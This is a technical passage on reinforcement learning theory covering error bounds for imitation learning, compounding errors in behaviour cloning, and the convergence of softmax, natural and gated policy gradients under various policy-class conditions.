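The formula is the same as before, except that ε is now an average over the states that the target policy visits. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, derive the same inequality for finite problems differently, using occupancy measures.

One of their examples shows that the average version is also nearly tight. An agent makes a single choice at the start, which sends it permanently to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step or to one that gives −1 per step. The target policy picks the good state with probability 0.9, and its imitator does so with probability 0.85. The policies differ by 0.1 in L1 distance, but only in the starting state, which has weight 1−γ in the average. For γ = 0.99, the average distance is 0.001 and the bound is 10, while the actual loss is 9.9.

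Averaging the error over states makes the definition work for policies that switch abruptly, such as the braking rule. If there are finitely many actions and the distribution over states is fixed in advance, then for any measurable policy, some network comes as close as desired on average. The target policy's own distribution d^π qualifies, because it depends only on the target and the environment. So for every such policy and every tolerance, some network has a return within that tolerance of the policy's return. Suppose a network is completely wrong in a strip around the braking rule's threshold and exact elsewhere. For its return to stay within 1 of the rule's return when γ = 0.99, the strip can take up one part in 20,000 of the rule's discounted time.

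To reach states that the target policy does not visit, the network must first act differently from the target in a state that the target does visit. The average includes that difference, and the bound assumes the worst possible return from that point on, so it covers the case where the network steers the vehicle into the strip and stays there.

This shows that some network does nearly as well as the optimal policy, but the size of the network still depends on the target policy, so it does not show that a single network can approximate every policy. Averaging also does not help when the target policy always picks a single action from a continuum, because its distance from any density is then 2 in every state.

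A premise about average error also has the practical advantage that training data can support it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that supervised learning methods typically come with bounds on the expected error under some distribution, not on the error for every possible input.

However, the bound places almost no constraint on behavior in rare states. Suppose that under the target policy a vehicle spends one millionth of its discounted time with a pedestrian directly ahead, and that the target always brakes while the network always accelerates. The distance between the two policies in those states is 2, which contributes 0.000002 to the average and at most 0.02 to the loss of return. A network could therefore meet a very strict average requirement and still be wrong in every such emergency. States that the target policy never visits have no weight, including any from which it could recover.

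### Compounding errors in imitation learning

The same problem arises in imitation learning, where the learner sees no rewards and trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. The simplest method, behavior cloning, uses supervised learning on the recorded states. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound because the learner's actions determine which states it meets next. Over a horizon of T steps with costs between 0 and 1 per step, a learner that disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the expert's states can incur an extra cost of up to T²ε. This is the average-case bound with T in place of 1/(1−γ).

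*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen of how quickly mistakes can accumulate. A predictor is wrong 1% of the time when it receives the correct previous output. When it has to use its own previous output instead, the quoted formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100 predictions.

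Whether mistakes compound depends largely on whether the agent can recover. Suppose the fallen state in the slipping example has an exit back to the path, and the target policy would take that exit at once. A network within 0.01 of the target in every state almost always takes the exit too, and its return is about 99.0. A network that is close only on the states the target visits may never take the exit, because the target never falls and so the network need not match it in the fallen state. Its return can still be 33.8.

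The performance difference lemma explains the gap when the two policies exchange roles. The loss is then an average over the states that the network visits, with advantages measured against the target. If the target's action values in any one state differ by at most u, the loss is at most

uε/[2(1−γ)],

where ε is now the average distance over the network's own states. In the version with an exit, u is 1.98 and the bound is 0.99. In the original version u is 198, because even the target policy cannot climb back, and the bound returns to about the size of the earlier one. Closeness in every state implies closeness on the network's own states, so the worst-case definition does provide something that the average over the target's states cannot.

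Ross and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a finite horizon, bounding the loss of return by uTε. They also propose an algorithm, DAgger, that aims to keep the policy close to the expert on the states the policy itself reaches. It runs the current policy, asks the expert what it would have done in those states, adds the answers to the data and retrains. The ε in its guarantee includes the error of the best policy in the class on all the states collected, so the guarantee is still weaker if the class cannot represent the expert's corrections.

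Later work studies how much of the quadratic growth is unavoidable when the learner has only N demonstrations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that behavior cloning with a deterministic expert achieves an error of order |S|H²/N, for |S| states and H steps, and that querying the expert cannot improve on this in the worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the error grows only linearly in H for deterministic experts when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most networks do, and is trained with the logarithmic loss.

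Their proof compares whole episodes instead of single steps. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, the loss is at most R times the probability that the two policies disagree at least once. When the policy class contains the expert, this probability falls at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, whatever the length of the episode.

This improvement reduces estimation error but not approximation error. If the architecture forces the policy to disagree with the expert with probability ε at every step, the chance of at least one disagreement in H steps can be close to Hε. With rewards of up to 1 per step, R equals H, and the loss is again of order H²ε. Foster and colleagues mainly assume that the policy class contains the expert, and leave a thorough study of the case where it doesn't to later work.

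Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study that case through the ratio of the learner's error to that of the best policy in the class. For the standard logarithmic loss, this ratio grows with the horizon, and for any objective of the same step-by-step kind, it must grow at least linearly. A learner can in principle keep the ratio constant, but Rohatgi and Block find a computational barrier to doing so. Even a constant ratio would not help an agent whose best available policy makes an error once in 200 steps.

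With continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the horizon. Suppose a target policy keeps an unstable system exactly at its balance point, and any deviation doubles at each step unless the agent corrects it. If a network's action is off by 0.0001 at the balance point and the network has not learned to correct deviations, the system is more than 1 away from that point after 14 steps. The quadratic bound is uninformative here because the L1 distance between the two deterministic policies is 2, the maximum possible. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, when the system may be unstable without control, for every learner there are problems where the error grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the expert's demonstrations are arbitrarily long.

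## Gradient ascent when every policy is representable

In a finite problem, a softmax table can come arbitrarily close to any policy. If the gradients are also exact, any shortfall in performance comes from optimisation. Gradient ascent on such a table converges to the global optimum if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, but on some problems it needs more updates than any computer could carry out.

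### Gradient domination

The simplest table stores the action probabilities themselves, which is called direct parameterisation. After each gradient step, the algorithm projects the numbers back onto the set of valid probabilities. The return is not a concave function of these probabilities, but it has a property called gradient domination, meaning that a policy far from the optimum always has a large gradient in some permitted direction.

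Let μ be the distribution from which training draws the first state, and ρ the distribution used to judge the result. Let G(π) be the largest first-order gain in the training return from moving π towards any other policy. Agarwal and colleagues prove that

J_ρ(π*) − J_ρ(π) ≤ D/(1−γ) · G(π), with D = maxₛ d^π*(s)/μ(s),

where π* is an optimal policy, d^π* gives its visits when it starts from ρ, and D is the distribution mismatch coefficient.

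The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, which expresses the left-hand side through the advantages of π*'s actions, weighted by how often π* visits each state. Replacing those actions with the best action in each state can only increase the sum. The gradient contains the same advantages but weights them by the current policy's visits, so the proof multiplies by the largest ratio of π*'s weights to the current policy's. This ratio is at most D/(1−γ), because a policy that starts in state s with probability μ(s) spends at least a (1−γ)μ(s) share of its discounted time there.

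In the two-state problem from the beginning, suppose γ = 0.9 and the policy has a separate probability for each state. The always-left policy's return from the left state is 8 below the optimum. If half the training episodes start on the right, the available first-order gain is 0.55 and D is 1.8, so the inequality limits the shortfall to 9.9. If only one episode in a thousand starts there, the gain drops to 0.0011 and D rises to 900, but the limit is still 9.9. If none do, the gain is zero and D is infinite, so the inequality gives no limit on the shortfall.

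For n states, m actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Agarwal and colleagues show that projected gradient ascent comes within ε of the optimum after about 64γnmD²/((1−γ)⁶ε²) updates. Here ε is the target shortfall in return, not the L1 distance that defines an ε-universal class. When γ = 0.9, the factor (1−γ)⁻⁶ alone is a million. The guarantee applies to the best policy found during the run, which may not be the last one.

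### What the softmax changes

Practitioners usually prefer scores to probabilities because scores can take any value and need no projection. With a softmax table, the gradient on a score is

∂J/∂θ(s,a) = 1/(1−γ) · d^π(s) π(a|s) A^π(s,a).

The new factor π(a|s) makes the gradient tiny for an action with a large advantage but a tiny probability, so gradient domination no longer follows. Near any deterministic policy, good or bad, all the gradients are close to zero.

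Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless prove that, with small enough steps and μ(s) > 0 in every state, the value of every state converges to its optimum. They first show that no state's value ever falls, so all the values have limits. If some action had a positive advantage in the limit, its probability would tend to zero, because the gradient tends to zero. Some scores would then diverge, and the proof shows that gradient ascent could not make them do so. The proof gives no rate of convergence, but they conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow, for example in the number of states.

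Gradient ascent can be slow even in a bandit, which has one state and lasts one step. The gradient with respect to an arm's score is the arm's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the mean reward. Suppose three arms give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01.

| Reward of the arm | Probability | Advantage | Gradient on its score | Gradient at uniform probabilities |
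|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.0011 | 0.122 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.0078 | 0.089 |
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.892 | −0.0089 | −0.211 |

The gradient with respect to the best arm's score is less than a hundredth of its value at uniform probabilities. The middle arm's score also rises seven times as fast as the best arm's, so the best arm's probability falls even though its score rises. The middle arm's score rises because the worst arm pulls the mean reward down to 0.892, below the middle arm's reward.

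With a step size of 0.4, the best arm's probability drops to about 0.0056 over the first 1,150 updates. It recovers only once the worst arm has become much rarer. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that, with three arms, the turning point comes when the best arm is (r₂ − r₃)/(2(r₁ − r₂)) times as likely as the worst, which is 4.5 times here. The best arm becomes as likely as the middle one after roughly 5,000 updates. In a similar bandit, Mei and colleagues started from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, and the policy was close to optimal within 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 updates just to move away from the wrong arm.

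### A rate with a hidden constant

Mei and colleagues supply the missing convergence rate. In a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall after t updates is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the best arm's lowest probability during training. Their proof shows that the gradient's norm is at least the best arm's probability times the shortfall. The convergence theorem of Agarwal and colleagues implies that c is positive but gives no explicit lower bound.

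In a bandit, a uniform starting policy solves this problem, because the best arm's probability then only increases. With three arms, the bound is 45/t, which guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.05 after 900 updates. From the bad start above, c is 0.0056 and the bound guarantees this shortfall only after about 3.2 million updates, although the policy reaches it in about 5,000. A lower bound of order 1/t shows that plain softmax ascent cannot converge at a faster rate.

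When there are many actions, even moderately rare ones cause delays. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) constructs a one-state problem in which softmax ascent stays at least 0.9 below the best estimated value for a number of updates proportional to the number of actions.

For problems with many states, Mei and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, with additional factors for the horizon and the starting distribution. Here c is the smallest probability of the optimal action in any state at any point in training. A uniform starting policy no longer keeps c large, because an optimal action can look bad while the policy in later states is still poor.

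Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, turn this effect into a lower bound. They allow exact gradients, a uniform starting policy and a uniform distribution over first states. For every γ above 0.96 and every sufficiently large n, they construct a problem with at most three actions per state in which softmax ascent with step size η needs at least

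(c₁/η) · n^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. The constants c₁ and c₂ are positive and do not depend on the problem. The exponent of n itself grows exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1−γ).

The main part of the problem is a chain of states. In each state, the agent can stop for a reward of about one half, or move on towards an eventual reward of nearly 1. Moving on has a higher return than stopping only if the agent also acts well in the states that follow. Until it learns to do so, moving on has the lowest expected return, and gradient ascent makes it steadily less likely. By the time the agent acts well in the later states, it hardly ever moves on, so the gradient stays small. Li and colleagues show that the number of updates each state needs is at least about the 3/2 power of the number needed by the state two places nearer the reward. Ignoring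 constants, if one state needs 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places further from the reward need at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

This worst-case construction requires n to be at least of order (1−γ)⁻⁶, which is more than a billion for γ = 0.97. Li and colleagues do not show that ordinary tasks have this structure, but they rule out any general guarantee of reasonable speed for plain softmax ascent, even with a table that can represent every policy. Poor coverage of the states does not explain the slow convergence either, because the mismatch coefficient is at most n when starting states are drawn uniformly.

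### Changing the objective or the update

One remedy is the logarithmic barrier, which adds (λ/(nm)) Σ log π(a|s) to the return. It contributes (λ/n)(1/m − π(a|s)) to the gradient on a score, which pushes up every probability below 1/m. If an action has a positive advantage, the return also pushes its score up, so the two contributions can cancel only if the action's probability is already above 1/m. When the gradient is small but nonzero, Agarwal and colleagues show that such an action has a probability of at least 1/(2m), so a near-stationary policy cannot give a good action a tiny probability. The number of updates needed is then polynomial in all the relevant quantities, although λ has to shrink with ε/D to keep the barrier from distorting the result.

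The natural policy gradient changes the update instead. For a softmax table, multiplying by the inverse Fisher matrix cancels both d^π(s) and π(a|s), and the update becomes

π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) · exp(ηA_t(s,a)/(1−γ)) / Z_t(s),

where A_t is the advantage under π_t and Z_t(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-armed bandit, each update raises the best arm's score by 0.1η relative to the middle arm's, however rare the best arm is. With η = 0.4, the two arms draw level after about 115 updates instead of 5,000.

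Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1, a uniform starting policy and η ≥ (1−γ)² log m, the natural policy gradient comes within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates. The proof solves the update rule for the advantage and inserts the result into the performance difference lemma:

J(π*) − J(π_t) = (1/η) · E[KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) + log Z_t(s)].

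The average is over the states that π* visits, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. When we sum over T updates, all the divergences cancel except the first and the last. What remains is at most log m because the starting policy is uniform.

The log Z_t terms need a separate argument. Applied to two successive policies, the performance difference lemma shows that a large log Z_t forces a large improvement in value at that update. Since values stay between 0 and 1/(1−γ), the total improvement is limited, and after the division by η these terms add up to at most 1/(1−γ)². The return never falls, so the last policy is at least as good as the average one. Its shortfall is therefore at most

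log m/(ηT) + 1/((1−γ)²T),

and the stated step size makes the first term no larger than the second.

| Method, with exact gradients | Updates to come within ε of the optimum |
|---|---|
| Projected ascent on probabilities | of order nmD²/((1−γ)⁶ε²) |
| Softmax ascent | of order 1/ε, with a constant that can be astronomically large |
| Softmax ascent with log barrier | of order n²m²D²/((1−γ)⁶ε²) |
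| Natural policy gradient | at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) |

With the rewards rescaled, the last bound gives about 63,500 updates for Li and colleagues' construction at γ = 0.97. The policy class is the same, so the entire difference comes from the update direction.

The bound for the natural policy gradient contains neither n nor D, but only if the advantages are known exactly, even in states the agent almost never visits. An agent that estimates them from experience needs about a million steps to see a one-in-a-million state once. This is why D and a condition number appear in the version of the bound that allows for errors.

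Mei and colleagues also analyse the more common entropy bonus, weighted by a temperature τ. The shortfall on the modified objective then falls exponentially with the number of updates, but the optimal policy for that objective differs from the original optimum. In the three-armed bandit with τ = 0.1, the new optimum chooses the best arm 73% of the time and the middle arm 27%. A bandit learner can use the bonus until the best arm leads and then switch it off, but when to switch depends on the unknown gap between the two best rewards.

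The exponential rate also has a hidden constant. According to Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (*Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, 2026), nobody has proved a polynomial bound for softmax with an entropy bonus. They replace the softmax with another map from scores to probabilities, derived from the Tsallis divergence, and use a matching regulariser. Under softmax, an action whose score is 50 below the only alternative has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². Under one version of the Tsallis map, its probability is about 0.7%, because probabilities fall as a power of the score gap instead of exponentially. With this approach they prove a polynomial bound for the last policy, even with noisy gradients, but the proof still requires a positive starting probability in every state.

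### Gating out the bad arms

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, keep the softmax and modify the gradient. They multiply each action's term by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the action's advantage times its surprisal, −log π(a|s). The gate leaves the terms for rare actions with positive advantages almost unchanged and makes those for rare actions with negative advantages very small. In the limiting version, it removes every term with a negative advantage.

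In the three-armed bandit, the limiting version removes the worst arm's term. The best arm's score then immediately starts to gain on the middle arm's, by 0.0019 per unit of training time (step size times number of updates), whereas under the plain gradient it initially falls behind by 0.0068 per unit. The two scores become equal after about 600 units instead of 2,000.

Mei and Osband prove a bound on the time until the best of K arms draws level with a wrong arm j, or the policy leaves the neighbourhood of that arm:

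4K/(Δ(1 − π₀(j))) · log(π₀(j)/π₀(1)),

where Δ is the difference in reward between the two arms and π₀ is the starting policy. The theorem covers the limiting version in continuous time. It assumes that the policy starts close enough to arm j and that the best arm has at least 1/K of the remaining probability.

The paper describes the bound as logarithmic, but only its last factor is. Under the theorem's assumption, 1 − π₀(j) is at most K times the best arm's probability, so the bound grows at least as fast as the inverse of that probability. For the three-armed bandit, the bound is about 27,500 units, more than ten times what the plain gradient takes.

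A direct calculation supports the method better. Suppose the rewards are 1, 1 − Δ and 0, and the best and worst arms both start with a small probability δ. To leading order, the plain gradient takes (1 + 2Δ)/(6Δ²δ) units of time to escape, and the gated gradient takes 1/(2Δδ). Both times grow in proportion to 1/δ, but gating removes one factor of 1/Δ. This agrees with an experiment by Mei and Osband. As they reduced Δ from 0.5 to 0.01, the plain gradient's escape time grew faster than 1/Δ, while the gated gradient's grew almost in proportion to 1/Δ.

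Their proof of convergence to the global optimum is for a somewhat different update, which multiplies each probability by an exponential of the positive part of the advantage and so resembles the natural policy gradient. For problems with many states, the proof assumes a unique optimal policy and a minimum share of visits for every state. According to one supporting lemma, the gated gradient favours the wrong arm only on a set of measure zero. This is too strong, because in the same bandit the gradient favours the middle arm at probabilities of 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10 and at all nearby values. The theorem does not need the lemma for bandits, because under its update the best arm's probability always grows relative to every other arm's.

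The results also require a separate set of scores for each state. Mei and Osband give a counterexample in which one parameter controls the probability p of an action in two equally likely states. The action earns 10 in one state and −100 in the other. The plain gradient drives p to zero, but the limiting gated version settles at p = 1/11 despite the large loss, for an expected return of about −4.1 instead of 0. In one experiment, however, gating helped a neural network that classifies handwritten digits recover from a bad start.

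*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves global convergence for softmax bandits that learn from their own reward-weighted samples, and finds that data from a different policy can speed up convergence under certain conditions. With several agents, the tabular convergence theorem can fail. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) describes two cooperating agents with separate softmax policies, where gradient ascent from some starting points converges to the worse of two deterministic joint policies. The agents can represent the better one, but they do not have a separate score for each joint action.

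### States that training does not reach

All the guarantees for problems with many states require training to reach every state that matters. The softmax gradient for the scores in state s is proportional to d^π(s), the share of visits to that state, so the scores for an unvisited state never change. This happens in the two-state problem when every episode starts on the left. A neural network's outputs in unvisited states do change as it learns from other states, but not in response to the rewards in the unvisited states.

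Mei and colleagues show that the requirement is necessary in general. Their example consists of several separate bandits, each a state that the agent never leaves. If training never starts in one of these states, gradient ascent can make the policy optimal in all the others while leaving it unchanged in that one. Mei and colleagues leave open whether the requirement is also necessary when every policy keeps returning to the same group of states.

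Visiting a state very rarely is almost as bad for gradient ascent as never visiting it. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of H + 2 states, similar to Kakade and Langford's row of states, where the policy takes the advancing action with probability below 1/4 in each state. For H = 600, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, even though the return is at least 75 below the optimum. On longer chains, many of the higher derivatives are also exponentially small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions do not help either. Algorithms that seek out unfamiliar states, such as E³ and R-MAX, solve the chain with a polynomial number of samples, so the chain itself is not hard.

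The mismatch coefficient D measures this need for exploration. It would equal 1 if training started from the optimal policy's distribution of visits, but choosing that distribution requires knowing the optimal policy. Starting uniformly across states keeps D at or below n, but this bound is little help when n is very large. A uniform start also requires being able to place the agent in any state, which may be possible in a simulator but usually isn't with a physical robot.

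## What has to hold when the policy class is restricted

The convergence results for tables rely on a separate parameter for every state and action, but a network of practical size has far fewer parameters. Even if the restricted class contains an optimal policy, gradient ascent may not find it. In the two-state problem with one shared probability, it can stop 8 below the best policy in the class. Several conditions weaker than universality still support a guarantee. The most demanding of them requires the class to contain certain improvements on its own members.

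### Closure under policy improvement

A one-step improvement of a policy π chooses, in every state, an action with the highest action value Q^π. A class is closed under policy improvement if it contains such an improvement for each of its members. In a finite problem, repeated improvement ends at an optimal policy, so a closed class contains one.

Bhandari and Russo prove that in a closed class every stationary point of the return is a global optimum. They need two further premises. Training must sometimes start in every part of the state space that an optimal policy visits. The other premise concerns the one-period objective

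B(θ′) = Σₛ d^θ(s) Σₐ π_θ′(a|s) Q^θ(s,a),

the value of using θ′ for a single step and θ from then on, averaged over the states that θ visits. As a function of θ′, it must have no suboptimal stationary points.

The proof starts at θ′ = θ, where B and the return have the same gradient, up to a constant factor, by the policy gradient theorem. If θ is stationary for the return, it is therefore stationary for B, so no policy in the class does better on B. By closure, no policy outside the class does better either, so no action has a positive advantage in any state the agent visits. These states include every state an optimal policy visits, so by the performance difference lemma no policy has a higher return.

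In the two-state problem, the class with one shared probability is not closed, but another one-parameter class is. Its policies always stay in the right state and cross from the left state with probability θ. For γ = 0.9, the return from the left is −(1+θ)/(0.1+0.9θ), which rises steadily from −10 at θ = 0 to −2 at θ = 1. Improving any policy in this class gives always-right, which is the policy at θ = 1, so the class is closed. Both classes contain the same optimal policy, but only the second is free of traps.

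Some classical control problems have closed classes of this kind. In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both. A linear policy's future cost is quadratic in the state, so improving the policy means minimising a quadratic in the action, which gives another linear policy. Suppose the next state is s + a, each step costs s² + a², and γ = 0.9. Improving the policy a = 0 gives a = −0.9s, improving that policy gives a ≈ −0.62s, and the optimal policy is a ≈ −0.59s. Bhandari and Russo show that gradient descent on the cost has no suboptimal stationary points here, provided it starts from a policy with finite cost. Threshold rules for deciding when to stop a process also form a closed class.

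The same case is hard to make for neural networks, because a one-step improvement usually switches abruptly between actions, while a standard network's action probabilities vary continuously with the state. In *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*, Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025) consider closure unlikely in a problem without special structure unless the class is approximately complete.

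Bhandari and Russo also treat approximate closure. Let g be the largest advantage available in a state, averaged over the states a policy visits. They bound the policy's shortfall in return by κg/(1−γ)², where the concentrability coefficient κ measures how well the starting states used in training cover the states where improvement is possible. If the class misses the full one-step improvement by at most δ on average, then g is at most δ at a stationary point, and the shortfall is at most κδ/(1−γ)².

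The trap in the two-state problem attains this limit. With half the episodes starting in each state, the always-left policy spends 5% of its discounted time in the right state, where staying has an advantage of 1.1. The class therefore misses an average improvement of only 0.055. With κ at about 1.73 for this policy, the bound is 9.5, which is exactly the difference between the policy's return of −10.5 and the optimal return of −1.

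### Separate parameters for each period

If a problem ends after a fixed number of periods and the policy has separate parameters for each period, the class only needs to contain an optimal policy. Bhandari and Russo prove this by working backwards. In the last period, the choice of action affects only the immediate reward, so a policy at a stationary point must act optimally there. Given optimal actions in the last period, the same argument applies to the parameters for the period before it, and so on back to the first.

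This argument requires that training sometimes start from each state and period that any policy in the class can reach, including the final period. This is usually possible with a simulator. The one-period objective must also have no suboptimal stationary points, but this condition is needed only when decisions in all later periods are optimal.

The requirement that the policy class contain an optimal policy fails even in the two-state problem with ten periods and a separate shared probability for each period. In the last period, the best action is to stay put in both states, which no shared probability can express, so the theorem does not apply. It also does not apply to a network that receives the time as an additional input, because such a network uses the same weights in every period, and a change that helps in one period can do harm in another.

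### The natural gradient as a regression

The next condition asks for a good linear fit to the advantages. Sutton and colleagues introduced its main ingredient, compatible function approximation, in the same paper as the policy gradient theorem. The idea is to approximate the advantage by w·∇log π_θ(a|s), a linear function of the gradient of the log-probability, and to choose w to minimise

E[(A^π(s,a) − w·∇log π_θ(a|s))²]

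over the states and actions that the policy produces. At the minimum, the errors of the fit are uncorrelated with every component of ∇log π_θ. Replacing the true advantages with the fitted ones therefore leaves the policy gradient unchanged, however poor the fit.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives Fw = (1−γ)∇J, where F = E[∇log π_θ ∇log π_θᵀ] is the Fisher information matrix. The natural gradient F⁻¹∇J is therefore w/(1−γ), so a natural gradient step adds a multiple of the regression coefficients w to the policy parameters θ.

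For a softmax policy with linear scores θ·φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) is a vector of features, the step raises each score by a multiple of w·φ(s,a). If the fit is exact, the probabilities change as they would for a tabular policy. The approximation error therefore measures how far the class is from being able to match the tabular update, and Sherman and colleagues treat a small approximation error as a form of closure.

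In the bound that Agarwal and colleagues derive for the natural policy gradient, the regression error contributes a term of order

√[(κ·ε_stat + D·ε_approx) / (1−γ)³].

Here κ is the condition number of the features, not the concentrability coefficient above. By the performance difference lemma, errors in the fitted advantages matter in the states an optimal policy visits, while the regression uses states visited during training. The ratio between these two state distributions is at most D/(1−γ), where D is the distribution mismatch coefficient. Multiplying this bound by ε_approx, taking the square root and dividing by 1−γ gives √(D·ε_approx/(1−γ)³).

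The estimation error ε_stat has the smaller multiplier because it comes from the difference between two linear functions, the one fitted to the samples and the best available. A linear function of ten features has ten coefficients, so if the training states determine them well, the fit is accurate in all other states too, however many there are. Agarwal and colleagues note that some starting distribution always keeps κ on the order of the number of features, and that it can be chosen from the features alone. The approximation error can take any form outside the training states, so its multiplier is still D.

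When every policy's action values are linear in the features, ε_approx is zero, and enough samples and updates bring the return as close to the optimum as desired. Otherwise, with γ = 0.99 and D = 100, ε_approx must be at most about 10⁻⁸ to keep the approximation term below 1. Because ε_approx is a squared error, the advantages, which can be as large as 100, must be accurate to about 0.0001.

A small error on the agent's own data can also mislead. If both states in the two-state problem share one score for going right, and half the episodes start in each state, then w tends to 0.95 × (−1.9) + 0.05 × 1.1 = −1.75 as the policy approaches always-left. The natural gradient therefore also pushes the policy toward always-left. The regression error tends to zero because the agent hardly ever goes right. But on the optimal policy's states and actions, the mean squared error is about 7.7, mainly because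 the fit assigns −1.75 to staying in the right state, where the true advantage is 1.1. Agarwal and colleagues therefore state their more general result in terms of a transfer error, which accounts for this shift in distribution.

### Policies with a well-conditioned Fisher matrix

The regression also leads to a guarantee for plain gradient ascent. Suppose that every eigenvalue of F is at least μ > 0 for all parameter settings. Researchers call such policies Fisher-non-degenerate. Suppose also that ∇log π_θ never has length greater than G. Since Fw = (1−γ)∇J, the length of w is then at most (1−γ)‖∇J‖/μ. Substituting the fit into the performance difference lemma gives

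J(π*) − J(π_θ) ≤ (G/μ)·‖∇J(θ)‖ + √ε_bias/(1−γ),

where ε_bias is the mean squared error of the fit on the optimal policy's states and actions. Every stationary point is therefore within √ε_bias/(1−γ) of the global optimum.

The two terms correspond to different causes of failure. In the two-state problem starting on the left, the return is stationary at θ ≈ 0.352. If θ is computed by applying a softmax to a score, the Fisher information there is 0.352 × 0.648 ≈ 0.23. The Fisher matrix is therefore far from degenerate, so the whole shortfall of 11.3 must come from the bias term.

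*A General Sample Complexity Analysis of Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Yuan, Gower and Lazaric, 2022) uses an inequality of this type to show that plain policy gradient needs about ε⁻³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the optimum, apart from the bias term. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods* (Fatkhullin, Barakat and colleagues, 2023) reduces this to about ε⁻² with an algorithm that also uses second-derivative information. *Closing the Gap* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of about ε⁻³ samples for an actor-critic method in which multi-layer networks represent both the policy and its values.

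Many common policies fail the condition. In a softmax table, adding the same constant to every score in a state changes no probability, so F always has a zero eigenvalue. Fixing one score per state removes this redundancy, but the Fisher information can still become very small. With one state and two actions, it is p(1−p), where p is the probability of one action. This is 0.25 when both actions are equally likely and about 0.001 when one has probability 0.999. If the optimal policy is deterministic, a run that converges to it must drive μ to zero.

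A Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation σ and a linear mean θ·φ(s) has the Fisher matrix E[φφᵀ]/σ², which stays well away from singular if the visited states have sufficiently varied features. The fixed σ prevents the policy from becoming deterministic, which limits the return it can achieve. The norm of ∇log π_θ is also unbounded unless the actions and means are bounded.

A neural network cannot satisfy the condition at every parameter setting. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, changing its incoming weights has no effect on the policy, so F is singular. With ReLU units, F is singular everywhere, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

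This last obstacle can be partly worked around. The gradient has no component in directions that leave the policy unchanged, so the derivation still works if w is the shortest solution and the smallest positive eigenvalue replaces μ. But that eigenvalue can be tiny, and no general result guarantees that it stays bounded away from zero during training.

### Aiming for the best policy in the class

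The conditions so far lead to the global optimum, or to within some error of it. Sherman and colleagues instead ask when training finds the best policy that the class contains. Their condition, variational gradient dominance, requires constants C and ε_vgd such that every policy π in the class Π satisfies

max_{π′∈Π} J(π′) − J(π) ≤ C · max_{π̃∈Π} ⟨∇J(π), π̃ − π⟩ + ε_vgd,

where the gradient is with respect to the action probabilities. The right-hand side contains the largest first-order gain from moving towards another policy in the class. Every class satisfies the inequality if ε_vgd is large enough, so the condition is useful only when ε_vgd is small. For the class of all policies, it reduces to the gradient domination property of tables, with ε_vgd = 0.

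Approximate closure implies this condition under mild regularity assumptions. If the class contains a policy close to the one-step improvement of π, moving towards that policy produces a large first-order gain whenever π is far from optimal.

Sherman and colleagues show that the converse fails, using a problem with a middle state and two outer states. In the middle state, action u leads to the first outer state and action b to the second, both with cost 0. Every action in an outer state leads back to the middle. In the first outer state, u has cost 1 and b has cost 0, and in the second these costs are swapped. The features are the same in all three states, so the policy must choose u with the same probability α in each.

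From the middle state with γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is about 4.74 × (α² + (1−α)²). This function is convex with a minimum of 2.37 at α = 1/2, and the condition holds with C = 1 and ε_vgd = 0. The class is not closed under policy improvement, because improving its best policy gives one that picks b in one outer state and u in the other. Bounds based on closure therefore allow a gap of more than 100 between the cost and its minimum, although no policy's cost can exceed 10.

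Variational gradient dominance is independent of whether the class contains an optimal policy. In the three-state problem, the condition holds, but the best policy in the class has a cost of 2.37, while a policy that could distinguish the states would have a cost of zero. In the two-state problem with a shared probability, the class contains an optimal policy, but the gradient is zero at θ ≈ 0.352, so ε_vgd must be at least 11.3.

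The convergence theorem concerns policy mirror descent. In each round, this algorithm estimates the current policy's action values and then picks the policy in the class that maximises them, minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. With a table and a penalty based on entropy, it coincides with the natural policy gradient. For m actions, the shortfall from the best policy in the class after K rounds is of order

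C²m^{3/2} / ((1−γ)³K^{2/3}) + ε_vgd

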